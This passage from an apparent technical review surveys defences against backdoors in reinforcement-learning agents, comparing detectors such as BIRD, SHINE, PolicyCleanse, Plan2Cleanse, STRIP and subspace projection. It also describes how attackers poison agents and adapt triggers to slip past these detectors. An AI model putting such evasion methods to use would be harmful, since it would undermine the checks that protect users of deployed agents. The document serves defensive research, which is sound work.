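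A defender can apply Neural Cleanse to an agent by treating each action as a label. Gong and colleagues tried this on agents trained with nine algorithms on BAFFLE's poisoned datasets. The method identified one of the nine agents in Walker2D, one in Carla-Lane, and none in Hopper or Half-Cheetah. They attribute the poor results to BAFFLE having no single target action, so no small pattern pushes many observations towards the same output. The robot tasks may also have been a poor fit for the method. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) consider Neural Cleanse inapplicable to continuous actions because there is no list of labels to try.

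Neural Cleanse also did badly in games with a few discrete actions. Yuan and colleagues retrained backdoored Breakout agents to ignore the patterns it recovered. When the real trigger appeared, the agents' average score was 11.5, down from 16.4 before retraining. *Plan2Cleanse* reports a drop from 16.25 to 6.45 in similar tests. A small pattern that always makes the paddle move left may exploit a quirk of the policy unrelated to the attacker's patch.

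Later methods therefore measure how a suspected trigger changes the agent's return. This works whether actions are discrete or continuous, and whether the attacker chose one target action or many.

### BIRD: searching with the value function

BIRD, by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Plan2Cleanse), exploits a side effect of poisoning. During training, the attacker gives high rewards for misbehaving in triggered states, so the value function learns to predict high returns there. The defender can look for a disturbance $\Delta$ that raises those predictions:

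$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q^\pi(s+\Delta,a),$$

where $\rho^\pi(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$. Penalties steer the search towards small, smooth patches, because known patch triggers are small and solid. The search samples disturbances and shifts towards those with high predicted value. It avoids following the value network's gradients, which could lead to inputs that raise the predictions without changing the agent's actions.

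The defender then runs the agent in a clean environment with and without the recovered disturbance and computes

$$\phi = \frac{\text{return with }\Delta - \text{return without }\Delta}{\text{largest possible difference}}.$$

A policy counts as backdoored if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower. The real triggers reduced the Breakout agents' average score from 298 to 8, which would give a $\phi$ of −0.97 if 298 were the largest possible difference. A clean agent's value function has not learned from false rewards, so the search should find a disturbance that either helps the agent or has little effect.

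Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on ten policies per setting, half of them backdoored. They also tried replacing the reward test with a threshold on the size of the recovered trigger, tuned to give the best result. The table gives F1 scores for the three settings where they compared the two tests.

| Setting | Reward test | Trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| Team of agents in StarCraft | 1.000 | 0.347 |
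| You-Shall-Not-Pass (one humanoid tries to run past another) | 0.667 | 0.263 |

Flagging all ten policies would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The trigger-size test therefore did worse than flagging everything, and the reward test did no better in You-Shall-Not-Pass. The threshold may be too strict for that game. The real trigger reduced the victim's share of wins from 52.8% to 16.5%, a relative drop of 69%, so a rule that requires a 90% drop would miss it if the rule measured wins.

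BIRD's reliance on the value network is a weakness. An agent can act without a value network, so a supplier can leave it out or supply a clean one, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The recovered trigger only approximates the real one. To remove a backdoor, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger, then retrains the agent. In Q*bert, the repaired agents scored 12,694 on average when the real trigger appeared. Agents retrained without the reset scored 0, so retraining on the recovered trigger alone did not protect them from the real one.

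### SHINE: starting from failed runs

SHINE needs neither a value network nor a clean environment, but it does need examples of the attack. The defender collects runs from the environment where the agent works and looks for the cause of the failures:

1. The defender fits a model that predicts the outcome of each run from its steps. In failed runs, the steps with the most influence on the prediction are the likeliest to contain the trigger.
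2. At those steps, the defender looks for the smallest part of the observation that still makes the policy choose the same action. This uses the policy network's gradients, so it requires white-box access.
3. The defender averages that part over the selected steps to obtain a patch, and discards it if it is too large, for example over 5% of the observation.
4. The defender retrains the agent in the same environment, with a limit on how much its behaviour may change in states without the patch.

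The second step works because a trigger overrides the rest of the observation. In an ordinary Breakout frame, the policy's action depends on the ball and the paddle, but in a triggered frame the patch alone may determine the action.

Yuan and colleagues scored how closely the recovered trigger patches matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In three Atari games, SHINE scored above 0.99 and Neural Cleanse scored between 0.21 and 0.30. In Pong, SHINE still scored 0.978 with only 20 failed and 180 successful runs. After retraining, the Breakout agents' score in the poisoned environment rose from 16.4 to 28.6. The whole process took about 17 hours on one graphics processor.

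These results need independent confirmation. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's official code, run on Atari games, did not reach the published performance, despite an email exchange with SHINE's first author.

SHINE also doesn't determine whether an agent has a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying it to any agent, because it does little harm to clean ones. In the clean version of Breakout, a clean agent's score fell only from 27.5 to 26.3. This avoids having to choose a threshold, but a buyer still can't learn from it whether the supplier cheated. SHINE also cannot start until the attacker has caused some failures, which would be unacceptable if they were twenty car crashes rather than twenty lost games of Pong.

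### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

PolicyCleanse looks for triggers made of an opponent's moves, as in *BACKDOORL*, by training an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. Each training episode has two phases:

- **Performing.** The opponent acts for 10 steps in the humanoid games, or 40 in a race between four-legged robots, and gains whatever the suspect loses.
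- **Observing.** The opponent does nothing for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards. The opponent gets a bonus of 1,000 if the suspect's performance collapses and a penalty of 1,000 if it does not.

The pause gives a backdoored agent time to fail, and it may also help distinguish a backdoor from clumsiness. A clean agent thrown off balance by an odd move might recover once the opponent stands still, whereas a backdoored agent keeps taking actions that make it lose for as long as the trigger stays in its memory.

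For a humanoid, falling over counts as a performance collapse. For the four-legged robots, the defender computes the anomaly index of the loss relative to 500 runs against an opponent that does nothing, and counts an index of 4 or more as a collapse. An agent counts as backdoored if any search finds a sequence that causes a collapse.

*PolicyCleanse* tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. After 2,000 training iterations, the search succeeded from at least 11.6% of random starting conditions for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. The defender therefore has to run several searches. If the searches were independent, 25 would give about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds at the lower rate, and seven would do the same at the higher rate. By combining searches, PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly. A run of 2,500 iterations took about six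 hours.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the clean agents differed from the backdoored ones in more than the backdoor. All the backdoored agents used a network with memory and learned by imitating recorded games. The clean agents learned by reinforcement learning, and in three of the four games their networks had no memory. Some of the backdoored agents' fragility may come from how they were trained, so clean agents trained by the same kind of imitation would have been a fairer comparison. In sumo, the backdoored agents often fell when the opponent did anything unfamiliar, even if that opponent had not begun to learn, so success there is weak evidence that the search works.

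PolicyCleanse can detect a backdoor without reading the policy's parameters, since the defender only has to play against the agent and observe its rewards. Its repair method does change the parameters, which may be why *Plan2Cleanse* lists PolicyCleanse as needing access to them.

### Why long triggers are hard to find

If an opponent has 10 possible moves at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of length 5 and 10 billion of length 10. A defender who tested 1,000 sequences per second would finish the shorter ones in 100 seconds and the longer ones in about 116 days. *PolicyCleanse*'s backdoored agents had triggers of 25 steps by default. Their opponents also had far more than 10 choices, since a humanoid sets 17 continuous values at every step.

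The search is feasible because sequences that only approximate the trigger can also activate the backdoor. *PolicyCleanse* calls these sequences "pseudo triggers". In several games they look like the real trigger, and where they differ, they still affect the agent's rewards in a similar way. For humanoids, 10 steps were enough to activate backdoors that the attacker had trained with a 25-step trigger.

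A trigger is much easier to find by random search if the backdoor tolerates some variation in it. Suppose that at each of 10 steps the backdoor accepts any five of the 10 possible moves. Then $5^{10}$ of the $10^{10}$ possible sequences work, or about 9.8 million, which is one in 1,024. A defender who tried 1,000 sequences at random would have a 62% chance of finding one.

In *Plan2Cleanse*, random search with up to 1,000 episodes per starting condition found a trigger in 58.6% of cases for the four-legged robots and 3.0% for the humanoids. If every episode had the same chance of success, about one random sequence in 1,100 would activate the four-legged robots' backdoors, and about one in 33,000 would activate the humanoids'.

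A backdoor's tolerance for inexact triggers also helps guide the search. If the suspect agent stumbles slightly after a partly correct sequence, the defender can keep the useful moves and vary the rest. If nothing happens until every move is right, all the failed attempts look alike, and a guided search does no better than a random one. An attacker could aim for this by training the agent to behave normally after near misses, as Ashcraft and colleagues did to prevent accidental activation. Neither *PolicyCleanse* nor *Plan2Cleanse* reports a test against a backdoor trained this way.

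### Plan2Cleanse: tree search in a simulator

Chen and colleagues replace the trained opponent with a planner, which works in a simulator and treats the policy as a black box. It looks for the sequence of opponent moves $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that costs the suspect agent the most reward:

$$\max_{a_{1:T}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the suspect's reward. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is a possible move by the opponent. The planner repeats four steps:

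1. It follows the existing tree from the starting state down to a leaf.
2. It picks a new move there, either at random from all possible moves or from the region around the best move tried so far.
3. It simulates the move and the suspect's response, continues to a fixed depth, and records the suspect's losses.
4. It passes the result back up the tree, scoring each move by the largest loss found beneath it.

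The region in the second step is a Voronoi cell, the set of moves closer to the best move than to any other move tried from that state. Suppose a move is a single number between −1 and 1, the planner has tried −0.8, 0 and 0.6, and 0.6 did the most damage. Its cell runs from 0.3, halfway between 0 and 0.6, up to 1. If the planner then tries 0.9 and it does even more damage, the next cell runs from 0.75 to 1. The planner thus searches promising regions more finely, while its random choices let it keep trying moves elsewhere.

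Scoring a move by its largest loss suits the task because a trigger is one damaging path among many harmless ones. But this score also favours sequences that did damage by chance, so the defender replays each candidate and accepts it only if it reliably causes the failure. The failure is a fall for humanoids and, for four-legged robots, a loss with an anomaly index above 4 compared with 500 random sequences.

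Chen and colleagues also tested a controller that assigns phones to base stations in a simulated wireless network. The attacker uses one device to send a sequence of crafted signal measurements. A trigger counts if another device loses a previously stable connection. The backdoors came in three levels, based on how often the trigger activated them.

The table shows the share of 500 random starting conditions from which each method found a valid trigger. Every method had up to 1,000 episodes per starting condition.

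| Test | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless, high responsiveness | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless, moderate responsiveness | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless, minimal responsiveness | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The largest gain over PolicyCleanse was 61.4 percentage points, on the least responsive wireless backdoors. PolicyCleanse did slightly better on the most responsive ones. The 1,000-episode limit also favours the faster method. In its original tests, PolicyCleanse reached about 80% against humanoids with 3,000 episodes.

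Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 environment steps to find a humanoid trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For four-legged robots, the figures were 384 and 1,296. The figure of 46 is surprisingly low, because it amounts to fewer than five sequences of 10 steps, and a tree search has little to guide it in its first few attempts. Random search usually found nothing in 1,000 episodes. The count may leave out some of the simulated steps, so these figures are weaker evidence than the success rates.

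The search found no triggers in clean agents. In a separate test with noise added to the rewards, it produced no false positives in 100,000 episodes. It can miss real triggers, though, and Chen and colleagues recommend repeating it with different random seeds. At a success rate of 73.5%, three independent searches would all fail only about 2% of the time. But triggers are probably harder to find in some policies than in others, so three searches of the same policy would all fail more often than that.

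Plan2Cleanse can also use the triggers it has found to defend the agent after deployment. When an opponent's move falls in a dangerous region, the planner simulates alternative actions for the agent and picks the best. In the humanoid race, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably comes from planning ahead rather than from disabling the backdoor.

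### Backdoors that cost little reward

BIRD, SHINE, PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse all assume that the trigger causes a clear failure, usually a large loss of reward. That held in their tests, where the attacks were designed to make the agent fail. Other attackers may want a subtler effect, such as making a trading agent buy one company's shares slightly too often while still earning nearly as much money as before.

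Under BIRD's threshold, a policy would be judged clean if its return drops by less than 90% of the possible range. A defender could lower the threshold but would then need many more runs. Suppose an agent's score averages 300 with a standard deviation of 40, and the backdoor lowers the score by 10 points. The difference between the average of $n$ runs with the trigger and $n$ without it has a standard error of $40\sqrt{2/n}$. For 10 points to equal two standard errors, $n$ must be 128. Testing 1,000 candidate triggers would take 128,000 runs, and about 23 harmless candidates would show a drop that large by chance.

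*PolicyCleanse* tested an attacker who knows the detector and makes the agent fail more slowly. The attacker sets a target for how badly the losing behaviour should perform, builds a backdoored agent, and runs PolicyCleanse on it. The attacker then makes the losing behaviour milder if PolicyCleanse finds a trigger, or more damaging if it doesn't. Each round halves the range of possible targets, and the attacker reached a suitable setting in 10 to 13 rounds.

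This attack escaped detection in all four games, with one agent tested in each. However, it was at least 19.6% less effective than the original attack. In three of the games, the triggered agents failed hardly more often than clean ones. They also took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene. *PolicyCleanse* therefore argues that attackers have little incentive to use it, but acknowledges that better attacks may exist.

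The argument works for an attacker who wants the agent to lose a match quickly, but it is weaker for one satisfied with a small loss repeated over thousands of runs. In the remaining game, a race between humanoids, the attack also appears to have escaped detection while still having a noticeable effect.

Chen and colleagues suggest that when an agent's reward doesn't capture the harm, defenders should define the harm themselves and search for inputs that cause it. Their wireless test checks whether another device loses its connection. A bank could likewise search for inputs that make a trading agent favour one company. This helps only with harms the defender has thought of.

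### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A search for damaging moves could also flag an ordinary weakness as a backdoor because, as *PolicyCleanse* notes, a player in a two-player game can manipulate what its opponent observes.

*PolicyCleanse* gives two reasons to think this did not happen in its tests. The search found nothing in clean agents, and most of the sequences it found in backdoored agents were closer to the real trigger than to normal play. Chen and colleagues took similar measurements for Plan2Cleanse. For humanoids, the recovered sequences were 2.51 from the real trigger on average, compared with 3.70 for normal play. For four-legged robots, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38.

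These results are encouraging, but normal play is an easy comparison. A more informative test would compare the recovered sequences with ones that make a clean agent fail, which a longer search might find. A defender examining a suspect agent also doesn't know the true trigger, so can't measure how close a recovered sequence is to it.

An agent that falls over whenever its opponent raises an arm is unfit for use, whether someone planted the weakness or it arose by accident in training. But a buyer who accuses the supplier of sabotage needs to show that similar agents don't share the weakness.

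### Triggers that change with the state

State-dependent triggers have no single pattern to recover, so BIRD uses a network that can produce a different disturbance for each state. This gives the search much more freedom, and with enough freedom it can find harmful disturbances for almost any policy. BIRD may avoid some of these false alarms because it maximises predicted value instead of damage. Chen and colleagues could not test this properly because they failed to build a strong state-dependent backdoor. When they let the trigger's shape and position vary in Space Invaders, the trigger reduced the agent's average score only from 580 to 510, or to 445 in the targeted version.

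Yuan and colleagues also struggled to make a moving patch work in Pong, where it reduced the score by 30.3% in the targeted attack and 1.2% in the untargeted one. They propose computing a separate mask for each state if someone builds a stronger attack. Defenders' failed attempts are weak evidence that attackers will fail too, and DGBA, the 2026 attack on a wheeled robot, succeeded with patches that varied during training. No one has reported testing BIRD or SHINE against DGBA.

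For Atari games, Chen and colleagues use a check that allows the trigger's pixels to vary from frame to frame, as long as the trigger stays in the same place. They divide the screen into 49 squares, paint over each in turn, and record whether the policy changes its action. If exactly one square makes a difference, it gets a vote as the trigger's location. The check needs frames in which the trigger is present, so it cannot discover a trigger in a clean environment.

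In tests on 1,000 frames, about a tenth of which contained the trigger, 70% to 94% of the votes went to the correct region. One trigger, a solid square, produced only 15 votes, 14 of them correct. When Chen and colleagues showed the same trigger to a clean agent, they got 18 votes, nine of them for a single region, so a defender would have to tell the backdoored agent from the clean one by the difference between 14 votes and nine.

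### Classifying whole policies

Defenders can also look for signs that backdoored policies share, without reconstructing a trigger. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the defender collects agents already labelled as clean or backdoored, extracts features from observations, and trains a second model to estimate the probability that an agent has a backdoor. The method requires access to the policy's parameters and covers triggers that alter observations, but not triggers made of an opponent's moves.

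A classifier of this kind can detect backdoors that cause only a small loss of reward, provided that its labelled examples include such attacks. Getting enough examples is difficult. Ashcraft and colleagues trained hundreds of clean and backdoored agents in their environments, but a buyer who could do that for a real task would have little need to buy an agent. Training that many agents might be worthwhile for a public repository, which could train the classifier once and apply it to every agent that users upload for the same task. The repository would have to add examples whenever attackers adopted a kind of trigger that the classifier had not learned to recognise.

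## Detecting triggered states from observations and network activations

If searching the policy finds nothing, a defender can still check each observation as the running agent receives it. STRIP blends the observation with others, Recover Triggered States compares it with a prediction, and a projection defence removes anything that clean observations never contain. Another method examines how the policy network responds to the unmodified observation.

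### STRIP: blending the observation with others

A fixed trigger has to work in any state, so it must override whatever else the observation contains. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this property to detect triggers in images sent to a classifier. When an image arrives, the defender takes these steps:

1. Draw $N$ clean images at random and blend each one with the incoming image, so that both show through.
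2. Run the network on the $N$ blends and record the probability $y_{n,i}$ that it gives to class $i$ for blend $n$.
3. Compute the average entropy, a measure of how unsure the network is:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

4. Raise an alarm if $H$ is below a threshold.

When a handwritten 8 is blended with a 3, the network usually spreads its probability across several classes. If the 8 carries a trigger, the network still assigns nearly all the probability to the attacker's class, so the entropy of its output is lower. With four classes, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.85 bits, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.24 bits.

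The defender can set the threshold from clean images alone, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below. Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered images in one combination and none in the other four. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough. Checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

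For an agent, action probabilities can replace class probabilities, but the method fits less well. A policy may give the same action high probability in most blends even when no trigger is present, for example if it nearly always stays still while the ball is high. Clean frames would then look triggered. Blending also makes less sense for a robot's joint angles, because the average of two postures is a third posture, in which the policy may still choose an action with high confidence. Some controllers output a single continuous action and no probabilities, so there is no entropy to compute.

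A state-dependent trigger should also escape detection by STRIP. Blending changes the state, so the pattern no longer fits it, and the network responds as it would to a clean blend. Gao and colleagues tested a similar trigger that works only on images from seven of ten classes, and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against it unless the defender has triggered examples to study.

They also tested an attacker who knows how the detector works and who blends triggered images with others, gives the blends random labels, and adds them to the training data, which trains the network to make uncertain predictions on them. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped. However, the clean entropies rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which would make a defender suspicious of the network. *Live Trojan Attacks on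 Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes this clue by adding terms to the training objective that keep the entropies of clean and triggered images close to their original values.

### Recover Triggered States: predicting the next observation

A classifier's images arrive in no particular order, but an agent's observations follow from one another. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, use this to spot observations that do not follow. (This is a different team from those behind BIRD and Plan2Cleanse.) Before deployment, the defender runs the agent in a clean environment and trains a network $T$ to predict the next state from the current state and action. At run time, the defender does the following:

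1. Compute the prediction $s^p = T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. Measure the distance $\|s_t - s^p\|_2$ between the observation and the prediction.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold $h$, give the policy $s^p$ instead of $s_t$, and use $s^p$ as the starting point for the next prediction.

The agent may have to act on a predicted state, and even a small error can matter because a policy can react very differently to two nearly identical states. Chen and colleagues therefore train $T$ to reduce both the error in the predicted state and the difference between the actions the policy takes in the predicted and real states. For one agent, including the difference in actions in training increased the average distance between predicted and real states from 0.17 to 0.31, but reduced the difference in actions from 0.35 to 0.08.

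They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 50,000 steps of clean data. The attacker showed the trigger for one step or two consecutive steps in every twenty. The table gives average returns for an agent at two points in its training.

| Training steps and trigger length | No attack | Attack, no defence | Defence trained on states only | Defence trained on states and actions |
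|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000, one step | 1,523 | 1,247 | 1,526 | 1,516 |
| 800,000, one step | 2,994 | 998 | 2,214 | 3,113 |
| 500,000, two steps | 1,523 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| 800,000, two steps | 2,994 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

The paper's headline figure is a loss of only 1.41% under attack. This appears to be an average over all four cases, but the loss in the third is 12%.

These results show that the agent can keep working, but not how well the method detects triggers. Chen and colleagues report no recall or false positive rate, and a defence that replaced many clean observations with good predictions would produce similar returns.

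Two steps is also a short attack. The attacker in BAFFLE showed the trigger for 20 steps in a row, during which the defender would be making predictions from earlier predictions. If the error grew by 20% at each step, an error of 0.3 would reach 1.9 after 10 steps and 11.5 after 20.

The method works better on triggers that falsify sensor readings than on triggers that are real events. When the trigger is an opponent standing still, the agent's observation is accurate, and a good model may predict it. If the model did flag the observation, replacing it would hide the opponent's real position from the agent. A patch present from the first step of an episode is also a problem because the defender has no clean state from which to start predicting.

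In camera images, a small patch may change the total distance between the predicted and observed images very little. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the actions the policy would take on each image instead, but they did not test this.

### Projecting the observation onto the clean subspace

Bharti and colleagues do not try to decide whether an observation contains a trigger. They change every observation, keeping only the kinds of variation that occur in clean states:

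1. Run the policy in a clean environment and collect $n$ states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, each a list of $D$ numbers. Subtract the average state.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j s_j^\top$ and its eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_D$. These are perpendicular directions, sorted by how much the clean states vary along them. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$.
3. Keep the first $d$ directions. Together they span the safe subspace $E$.
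4. At run time, replace each observation $s$ with its projection $\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i^\top s)\,u_i$, and give that to the policy.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, and clean states lie only between $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Because clean states vary only along the first axis, the projection keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to 0. If an attacker moves $(3,0)$ to $(3,5)$, the projection returns $(3,0)$ and the agent acts as it would have without the trigger. If the attacker moves $(3,0)$ to $(5,0)$, the projection leaves the trigger intact, even though no clean state lies at $(5,0)$, because it removes changes based on their direction and not their size. If the attacker moves $(3,0)$ to $(5,5)$, the projection removes the change in the second coordinate, but the policy still receives $(5,0)$.

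The method therefore depends on the subspace assumption, which is that every trigger lies entirely in $E^\perp$, the set of directions perpendicular to $E$. The attacker may choose any trigger in $E^\perp$, including one computed from the whole history of states, so the method also covers state-dependent triggers.

### What the guarantee promises

Bharti and colleagues prove that the protected agent does nearly as well under attack as the best policy does without one. They assume that the backdoored policy is optimal in clean states, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that triggered observations are not too large on average (at most $B$). They also assume that the policy changes smoothly, so that a small change in the state changes the action probabilities by at most $L$ times as much. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

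$$V^* - V \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon,$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the optimal policy without an attack and $V$ is the value of the protected policy under attack.

The first term comes from discarding small but real variations in clean states, and more data cannot reduce it. The second, $\varepsilon$, is the error from estimating the subspace with a limited sample. The trigger adds no separate term because an exact projection onto $E$ removes it completely.

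To reach a given $\varepsilon$, the defender needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\|\Sigma\|^2}{\delta_*^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\left(D+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

clean samples. Here $C$ is a constant, $K$ reflects how often extreme states occur, $\|\Sigma\|$ is the largest variance in any direction, and $\delta_* = \lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1}$ is the gap between the smallest variance kept and the largest discarded. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many samples, and so does halving the gap. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many.

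The bound is also loose for agents that plan far ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in value. The first term multiplies $L$ and the square root of the discarded variance by 10,000, so the guarantee is informative only if their product is below 0.01. In practice, the defender can discard only directions in which clean states hardly vary.

### The original experiments

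Bharti and colleagues came close to this ideal in their experiments. They kept every direction with a variance of at least $10^{-10}$ and tested the method on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent reads 32 numbers from the game's memory instead of the screen. One of these numbers is always 0 in normal play, and the trigger sets it to 255. The backdoored agent then walks up to its opponent and lets itself be hit. In Breakout, the trigger is a six-by-six-pixel square in the top left of the playing area, and the backdoored agent stops moving when the square appears.

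With enough clean samples, the protected agents played as well under attack as the backdoored agents did without the trigger. Each score is an average over four trials of five episodes.

The number of samples needed depends largely on the size of the safe subspace, because $n$ samples can span at most $n$ directions. In Boxing, the subspace had 24 dimensions, so a few dozen samples were enough. In Breakout, it had about 20,000 of a possible 28,224, and the tests of different subspace sizes used 32,768 samples. Bharti and colleagues took each sample from a separate episode, and that many separate test drives would be a lot for a carmaker. They found that about twice as many correlated samples also worked.

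The defender also has to choose $d$. If it is too small, the projection removes information that the agent needs to play, and if it is too large, the projection leaves the trigger in. Performance fell in both cases. Bharti and colleagues set $d$ at the point where the variances drop sharply.

### A missing tile in Breakout

Both of these triggers use a part of the observation that hardly changes in clean play. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis put the trigger in a part that does change. They used the same poisoning method as the strong version of TrojDRL to train a Breakout agent to misbehave when a tile is missing from the middle of the wall.

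The projection removed a square patch in the corner, as before, but it did not help against the missing tile. Using more clean samples did not improve the protected agent's performance. Changing the size of the subspace made little difference, apart from a slight improvement above 25,000 dimensions.

The ball knocks out tiles in every game, so the wall's pixels vary in clean frames and the projection preserves them. But the rules of the game make this particular gap practically impossible, so the backdoor does not fire during normal play. The safe subspace contains every weighted sum of clean frames, including many images that the game never shows. Like the point $(5,0)$ in the two-dimensional example, the missing tile lies in a permitted direction, but no clean state occurs there.

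This is consistent with the proof, which covers only triggers in $E^\perp$. It shows that the subspace assumption excludes triggers that an attacker can easily build, and an attacker who knows the defence has good reason to use them.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis also report that the defence took several days to run, longer than training the agent. This is a drawback because the method is meant for users who lack the resources to train their own agents.

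### The projection defence on a mobile network

*ORAN-DEFEND* tests what happens when a trigger lies partly inside the safe subspace. Its agent controls a mobile network and observes eight measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. The projection keeps 20 directions. The method also adds a detector that measures the distance between an observation and its projection, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for clean states. In the two-dimensional example, the distance is 5 for $(3,5)$ and 0 for $(5,0)$.

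The researchers first adapted four attacks so that their triggers lay entirely in $E^\perp$. The projection recovered all of the lost return, and the detector's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. These triggers were built to satisfy the method's assumption, so the results confirm that the method works when that assumption holds. The researchers then used the full triggers, without moving them into $E^\perp$. The table compares the projection with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress clean observations and rebuild them.

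| Attack | Length of the trigger's part in $E^\perp$, relative to the whole | Lost return recovered by projection | Lost return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For the last three attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.62, close to guessing. An autoencoder probably does better because it can learn that clean observations fill only part of the subspace, just as the clean states in the example stop at $(4,0)$.

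However, the task is easy for any defence that alters observations. The agent chooses between a normal action and a harmful one, and the normal action is always right. A defence that showed the agent the same average clean observation at every step would probably also score close to 100%. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the autoencoder would preserve the details a Breakout player needs.

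The projection can fail if the supposedly clean data contains triggered observations. In another test, when these made up 10% of the data used to estimate the subspace, the projection's recovery against the full BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to 0% because the trigger's direction had become part of the "safe" subspace.

### Watching the policy's activations

Because the missing tile passed through the projection, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis looked for triggers in the activity of the policy's neurons instead. They used Ashcraft and Karra's lava-crossing game, again with a cross of lava squares as the trigger, and trained a clean agent and a backdoored one for 60 million frames each. Without the trigger, both agents reached the goal in about 95% of 1,000 episodes.

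They first checked whether the trigger affects the neurons. They recorded the activations of 256 neurons in the part of the network that chooses actions, using 3,682 samples with the goal in view and 3,219 with the trigger in view. For each neuron they applied the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Some neurons' activations differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level.

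This evidence is weaker than it seems. With 256 tests at the 5% level, about 13 neurons would pass by chance, and samples from the same episode are not independent. More importantly, the goal is a green square and the trigger is a cross of lava, so a clean agent's neurons would presumably respond differently to them too. The clean agent's response to the same cross would have been a better comparison, but the paper does not report it.

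The detector itself relies on neither the goal nor any triggered examples:

1. Run the agent through 10,000 clean episodes and record its activations.
2. For each neuron, set a lower and an upper limit, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its clean values.
3. At run time, count the activations that fall outside their limits.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, flag the episode.

With these percentiles, each neuron is outside its limits in about 4% of clean samples. Out of 256 neurons, about 10 would be outside at any moment, so the threshold has to allow for that. (The paper gives 64 neurons in its description of the detector and 256 elsewhere. Bentham's Gaze, the researchers' own summary, gives 256.)

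Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tried nine pairs of limits and 80 thresholds. The best combination detected 92% of triggered episodes and flagged 3% of clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. The highest AUROC was 0.98, though the paper's introduction gives 0.96.

The 92% and 3% come from the best of 720 combinations, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing among them. A defender with only clean episodes could set the threshold for a 3% false positive rate, but could not tell which pair of limits would catch the most triggers. The choice of pair may not matter much, since most of the nine pairs had an AUROC above 0.95.

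A bigger problem is that attacks are likely to be rare. If the trigger appears in one episode in 1,000, the detector will raise about 30 false alarms for each real one. The defender also has little time, since the 1,000 triggered episodes averaged only about three samples with the trigger in view. The paper scores whole episodes, so it does not show how often the alarm would come before the agent steps into the lava.

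The researchers tested the detector only in this game. They did not try it on the Breakout agent whose trigger had worked despite the projection.

### Why a hidden trigger should show, and when it might not

In an ordinary feedforward policy, the observation can influence the action only through the last hidden layer. If adding the trigger to a state left that layer's activations unchanged, the agent would choose each action with the same probability as before. The trigger of a working backdoor must therefore change those activations, however natural it looks in the image.

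But the changed activations may still be normal. Suppose the target action in Breakout is to stay still. The policy also stays still in thousands of ordinary frames, and a triggered frame could produce the same activations as one of those. A defender would then have to notice that the activations do not fit the frame, for example that the network is responding as if the ball were high when it is about to land. The lava results suggest that ordinary poisoning does not hide a backdoor this well, but they come from a single backdoored agent.

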